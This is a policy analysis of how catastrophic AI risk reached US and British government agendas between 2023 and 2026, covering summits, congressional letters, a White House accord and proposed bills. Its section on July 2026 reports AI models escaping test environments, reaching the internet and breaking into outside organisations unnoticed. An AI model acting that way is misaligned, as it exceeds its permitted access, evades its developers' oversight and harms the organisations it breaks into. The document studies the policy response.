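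## Events that put the risk on government agendas, 2023 to 2026

Events brought catastrophic AI risk to governments' attention in 2023 and again in September 2026. That month, dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action on AI within three days of one researcher's resignation, whereas ControlAI needed about a year to get 100 British legislators to sign a statement that mentions extinction. Both times, governments mostly responded with new offices and voluntary agreements with AI companies, and Congress passed no law on the subject.

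### The letters of 2023 and the Bletchley summit

Few politicians had much reason to think about advanced AI before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Four months later, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking developers to pause for six months. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed, including Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The signatories wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the companies refused, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. The companies carried on, and no government imposed a moratorium.

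Politicians found it easier to agree with the statement on extinction that followed in May, probably because its signatories asked for no specific policy, so a minister could call the risk a global priority without restricting anyone.

Britain changed course quickly. On 29 March 2023, a week after the pause letter, Rishi Sunak's government published the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Ministers planned no new AI law or regulator, and the paper mentioned existential risk only briefly, as an example of a low-probability, high-impact risk. In late May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the government said afterwards that they had discussed existential threats. Two weeks later he announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety.

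*Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) attributes the British shift to a perceived crisis and to the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. The dates fit this explanation, but Sunak had other reasons to want a summit. It gave Britain a leading role in technology policy after Brexit and imposed no costs on business. The British case therefore can't show how much influence the argument about extinction would have had if acting on it had been expensive.

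The government also had money available through a taskforce it had announced in April 2023, largely to build up Britain's own ability to develop AI. Ian Hogarth, an investor who had just published an essay about the dangers of racing towards "God-like AI", became its chair in June and turned it towards testing advanced models. The taskforce later became the AI Safety Institute. Hogarth acted as what Kingdon calls a policy entrepreneur, attaching an existing programme to a problem that had just become prominent.

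A few days before the summit, Sunak warned in a speech that, in the most extreme and unlikely cases, humanity could lose control of AI completely. In the same speech, he said Britain would not rush to regulate.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed its declaration along with the EU. Several companies agreed to let governments test new models before release, and the governments asked Bengio to lead the review that became the *International AI Safety Report*. None of this was legally binding. Biden's executive order, issued two days before the summit, placed stronger requirements on companies than anything agreed at the summit.

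Even then, some leaders wanted to discuss other harms. In a London speech on the first day, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether it is not "existential" for an elderly man when he loses his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm.

### Paris and the turn to competitiveness

Safety was still a main subject at the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies promised to set out which risks would make them stop developing or deploying a model. By the time of the Paris summit in February 2025, Trump had returned to office and revoked Biden's order. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that rivalled the best American ones at a much lower reported cost, and European leaders feared falling behind the United States and China.

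France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, and President Emmanuel Macron used it to promote €109 billion of investment in AI in France. Vance gave his speech about opportunity and "hand-wringing" there. About 60 countries signed a closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which had little to do with catastrophic risk, but the United States and Britain refused to sign it. Dario Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity.

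The evidence of danger had not weakened since Bletchley. The first full *International AI Safety Report* came out less than two weeks before the Paris summit, so officials there had a better account of the risk than those at Bletchley, but they did less with it. This is one reason to doubt that governments will act if the problem is explained to them well enough. No alarming incident had kept the subject in the news, and interest faded much as it does in Downs's issue-attention cycle. As Downs also expected, the institutions mostly survived. Britain's institute, for example, got a new name but kept testing models.

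### Claude Mythos and the letter of May 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that more than 99% of the flaws it had found had not yet been fixed. Within three days, Reuters reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, had warned the heads of banks about the model.

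On 13 May, 35 members of the House, 19 Republicans and 16 Democrats, wrote to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026). They asked for a plan to handle large numbers of newly discovered software flaws, help for the people who maintain widely used free software, and early access to powerful models for trusted defenders. They also asked for a process to detect sudden jumps in AI's abilities, including its ability to help people make weapons and to carry out AI research, and to brief Congress promptly.

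The signatories included Krishnamoorthi, Lieu, Beyer and Moran, who had each spoken about more extreme dangers or proposed bills about them. But the letter is about foreign adversaries and criminals who might steal, copy or abuse a model. It does not discuss a model that escapes its developer's control, and it proposes no new legal duties for AI companies. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to the administration about Mythos the same day and linked it to "intensifying AI competition with China" (Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (2026)).

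The concern about Mythos spread easily across party lines because officials already knew what a cyberattack was and had procedures for reporting software flaws. Members could sign the letter without believing in superintelligence, so it is only modest evidence that they had accepted the argument about losing control.

The White House moved more hesitantly. Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed the ceremony over concerns that the order could harm American competitiveness, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. He signed it privately on 2 June. It invited developers to submit their most advanced models for a security review before release, and allowed 30 days for the review, down from 90 in the draft. Another law firm, Alston & Bird, noted that the order expressly disclaimed any power to require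 licences or advance approval.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different power under an export control law to require a licence for the public distribution of a leading Anthropic model. Members of Congress questioned the decision in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). The administration was therefore willing to impose a binding restriction when a particular model worried it, although it generally opposed regulation.

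On 4 August a group of senators complained about "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" and asked what standards and legal authority the administration was using (Office of Sen. Warner (2026)). They also supported action against the risks of "misalignment in the models themselves", which the House members had not mentioned in May. By then, models at several companies had broken into other organisations' computers.

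### The July incidents

In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped a test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face. On 30 July Anthropic revealed that three of its models had hacked three organisations, the first in April, as Rep. Casar's office recounts in a letter to the company. Meta also reported an escape. OpenAI's model reportedly went unnoticed for days, and Anthropic missed its own incidents for months.

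These break-ins did far less damage than the oil spills and earthquakes that Birkland studied, but they fit his definition of a focusing event because they suggested that something worse could happen later. Until then, a sceptical legislator could say that AI systems had misbehaved only in artificial experiments. Now they had broken into real companies without anyone telling them to, and their developers had been slow to notice.

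On 31 July, Public Citizen's open letter *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) called on Congress to open an investigation immediately. On 10 August, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) called the incidents a possible "canary in the coal mine" and asked the House speaker, Mike Johnson, for open hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath.

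All 19 people who signed this request were Democrats, and only one of them, Ro Khanna of California, had also signed the letter about Mythos. The letters differed in more than the type of risk they covered. Casar and his colleagues also wrote about mass unemployment and called for regulation, and many of them came from the left of their party. Republicans might have signed a narrower request, so the lack of Republican signatures doesn't show that they cared about hacking by foreigners but not about AI that acts on its own.

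The summer's incidents also led to the most drastic proposal yet from members of Congress. On 3 September Sanders and Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had written safety rules. They cited the escapes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as reasons, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

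*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines the systems it would ban in two ways. The first definition covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The second covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This second definition is closer to the usual meaning of AGI than of superintelligence, and a strict regulator might decide that some existing models already meet it.

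The bill would set up a cabinet-level agency to look for dangerous abilities in AI systems, supervise their removal and enforce the ban. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements against superintelligence. *Reason* magazine reported that by November Casar was calling a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

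### An employees' letter and a resignation

While the incidents were coming to light, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it (Fortune, 2026). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) reproduces a rough count in which about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the evening of 28 July, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google.

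The signatories wanted the world to be able to slow AI development later if it had to, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The request was reasonable but hard to turn into a news story or a bill. A legislator could support research into pacing tools without learning that many of the signatories feared for humanity's survival.

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade" and accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". By the next day his post had more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026).

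Colleagues still at Anthropic then backed him up. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks said developers carried on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they thought less responsible rivals would otherwise get ahead, as Common Dreams reported. That Saturday, Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow the growth of their models' abilities. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026).

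These events made it hard to dismiss Coxon's warning as one unhappy employee's opinion. Members of Congress could still suspect the companies' motives, but they could no longer say that people inside the companies thought the idea was absurd.

### Congress in September

By 11 September dozens of members of Congress had called for action. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, demanded a classified briefing for all senators. Sanders organised a closed briefing with three experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, and Hawley sent Altman 16 questions about the Hugging Face break-in. Hawley and Blumenthal also pressed for a vote on their bill to test advanced systems (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

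OpenAI emailed congressional offices on 9 September urging them to pass basic safety legislation, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). The company had opposed strict rules in the past, so its support removed one possible obstacle, at least to a moderate bill.

The talks with the best chance of producing a law involved the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and two Republicans. John Thune, the majority leader, could schedule a Senate vote, and Ted Cruz chaired the committee that would handle the bill. LaCasse reported that, according to people familiar with the negotiations, Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motivation. But Roll Call reported that the senators were building on a bill from the previous Congress. The resignation seems to have sped up work already under way, much as the comet that hit Jupiter sped up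 the search for asteroids.

Other leaders were less interested. The House had four days of business left before the election, and Johnson planned to spend some of that time on a data centre bill. He told reporters that AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", and that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warnings as fear of data centres and of change, dressed up in well-written tweets, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026). The Pentagon was in a legal dispute with Anthropic at the time, which may have made him less receptive. Senate Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch on 15 September, several of them told Roll Call.

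The next day Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the election. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek unanimous consent, which any senator can block, for a short bill requiring a "kill switch" that companies would control. He thought passing a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election, and probably in the session after it too.

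### The White House Accord

Trump called the danger a hoax on 14 September, but on 29 September he signed an agreement about it with six companies. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic promised internal controls, internal and external audits, and oversight by their boards. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the agreement as voluntary. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

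The administration may have been responding to public alarm, trying to make a law seem unnecessary, or both. The Accord had no deadlines, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

On 3 December, officials from the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed on a schedule. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work and that the promises are still voluntary.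 Michael, who had dismissed the warnings in September, attended as one of the task force's vice chairs.

The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That fairly describes what went wrong in July. In their May letter, members of Congress had worried about people misusing AI, whereas the Accord deals directly with AI that does something its developer did not intend.

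An auditor could find problems that a company had missed or chosen to overlook. But a voluntary agreement gives the government no clear power to punish a company that hires a weak auditor or ignores a bad report, and it does not bind companies that haven't signed, such as Microsoft and Amazon. An earlier voluntary agreement is a discouraging precedent. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, promised the Biden administration that they would test their models internally and externally before release, but three years later Anthropic took months to notice that its models had hacked other organisations.

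### Talks between the United States and China

After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported. Mark Beall had recommended similar measures to Congress in June 2025, although nothing suggests that his testimony led to the announcement.

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

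Joe Biden and Xi had gone a little further on paper in November 2024, when both governments recorded their agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new channel could matter more in practice, because a government that discovers an escaped model on its networks will want to know quickly whether the other side released it on purpose. American officials have argued against regulation by claiming that China would never discuss such risks. The talks also weaken that claim, but only a little, because neither country has promised to limit what its companies build.

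### Why attention rose when it did

Insider testimony, the incidents, AI's growing abilities, public opinion and the election could each help explain the September 2026 surge. The table compares how members of Congress responded to four developments that year.

| Development | What was new | Response in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos, announced 7 April | A large gain in hacking ability | After five weeks, 35 members of both parties asked for voluntary measures |
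| Escapes disclosed in July | AI systems broke into real companies on their own | By mid-August, requests for briefings and a letter from 19 House Democrats seeking hearings |
| Employees' letter, 28 July | More than 1,000 insiders asked for the means to slow AI | No reaction on the scale of September |
| Coxon's resignation, 8 September | Insiders spoke plainly about extinction within years | Within three days, dozens of members called for action |

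The timing strongly suggests that insider testimony, rather than the incidents, was the trigger. Members of Congress reacted to Coxon within days, and many named him. They had been quieter after the incidents, and the summer recess doesn't explain the difference, because Congress was also in recess when Coxon resigned.

Yet Congress had not panicked when insiders warned it before. In an open letter of June 2024, employees of AI companies warned that AI systems could become autonomous and cause significant loss of life, The Spokesman-Review reported. These earlier warnings were less blunt than Coxon's, and far fewer people read them. Lichtenberg (2026) also observed in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon's message was not new.

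The incidents are probably the main reason that a similar message had a much larger effect in 2026. When Coxon warned that companies could lose control of AI, they had just admitted to losing control of some. Hawley responded to both the warning and the incidents, since he asked about the Hugging Face break-in the week Coxon resigned, well over a month after it happened. The incidents could also move legislators without Coxon's warning, because Sanders and Casar announced their bill five days before he spoke. But Sanders had long been warning about AI, so the incidents may have influenced when he acted more than what he believed.

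Both of these explanations depend on gains in capability. Weaker models could not have broken into Hugging Face and would have given Coxon less reason to resign. Mythos also introduced many members to the idea that an AI system might be too dangerous to release. But capabilities had been growing quickly for years, and they did not change enough in the second week of September to alarm dozens of legislators at once.

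In a Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cited in December, 91% of Americans thought the country should establish safety guardrails for AI, and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. One poll also can't show whether public opinion had changed before September, but it suggests that a member of Congress who spoke up took little risk with voters. Bill Foster said AI was consistently one of the top issues, if not the top issue, when he talked to voters at home, although he had long been interested in the subject and may have met many people who shared his interest.

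The election gave Democrats a reason to accuse Republicans of doing nothing, and most of the members who spoke up were Democrats. If campaigning had been the main motive, interest would probably have dropped after 3 November. Instead, members founded the new House caucus that month and published detailed bills in December. Democrats had won by then and were preparing to govern, which could also explain this activity, but the timing makes it unlikely that campaigning was the only motive.

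The most plausible account is that the incidents gave legislators a real problem to point to and Coxon made it urgent. This judgement rests on one case, which doesn't show how much a similar resignation would have achieved in a quieter year. It also explains only why the risk got legislators' attention, because neither the incidents nor Coxon's warning showed which rules to adopt.

### Why attention did not become law

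The lack of time before the election only partly explains why Congress passed nothing. Congress met again in November and had not passed a law on catastrophic risk by early December. It can also act within weeks when its leaders agree. In March 2020, it passed a large pandemic relief law two weeks after Trump declared a national emergency.

Johnson controlled what the House voted on and thought emergency rules would let China win the AI race. Trump opposed restrictions on AI companies and could veto a bill. A Republican who supported regulation therefore had to oppose both of them shortly before an election. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring, rejected the word "hoax", but even he wanted the industry to work out how to regulate itself first.

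Supporters of regulation also had no single bill to rally behind. Their proposals ranged from Kennedy's kill switch to a ban on superintelligence, and Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had not published the text of theirs. Disagreements among members of Congress suggest that regulating AI is harder than Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, implied when he told Solender it was "so straightforward" compared with reducing the national debt. The original FRONTIER Act, for instance, would have barred states for three years from making their own laws on AI development. Some Democrats and safety advocates disliked it for that reason, while Republicans generally wanted a single national standard.

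California had already settled many of these questions. By 10 September its governor had signed two more laws, which the legislature had passed before Coxon resigned. One requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new models, and the other sets up a register of AI auditors. LaCasse reported that they take full effect only in 2028 and 2029. State legislators could pass these laws because they had argued over similar bills since 2024 and did not need Trump's signature.

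Divided responsibility also slowed Congress. Several committees share the subject, since AI affects national security, energy, jobs and consumer protection, and some members worried that a select committee would take over their work. Many Democrats expected to control Congress in January, when they could write a stronger bill, so they had less reason to compromise with Cruz in the autumn. The Accord gave Republicans another argument for waiting, because they could say the companies had already promised to act.

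By December the proposals had become much more specific. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in force.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Republican Celeste Maloy | Democratic senator Adam Schiff | Democrat Lori Trahan |
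| Who tests models | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main requirement | Models must meet government safety standards before a company uses or releases them | Developers need approval before each release | A testing regime without binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the employees asked for in July. It would let the government limit how fast a company increases its models' abilities and require human oversight of AI that does AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let regulators ban fully automated AI research.

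The revised FRONTIER Act shows how hard it is to satisfy both parties. It no longer overrides state laws, but Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-wrote the original, was not formally supporting it in early December, though Trahan was still talking to him. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but they will still need Republican votes to get most bills through the Senate. They will also need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override his veto. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed quickly, most of its measures would not take effect for another 18 months.
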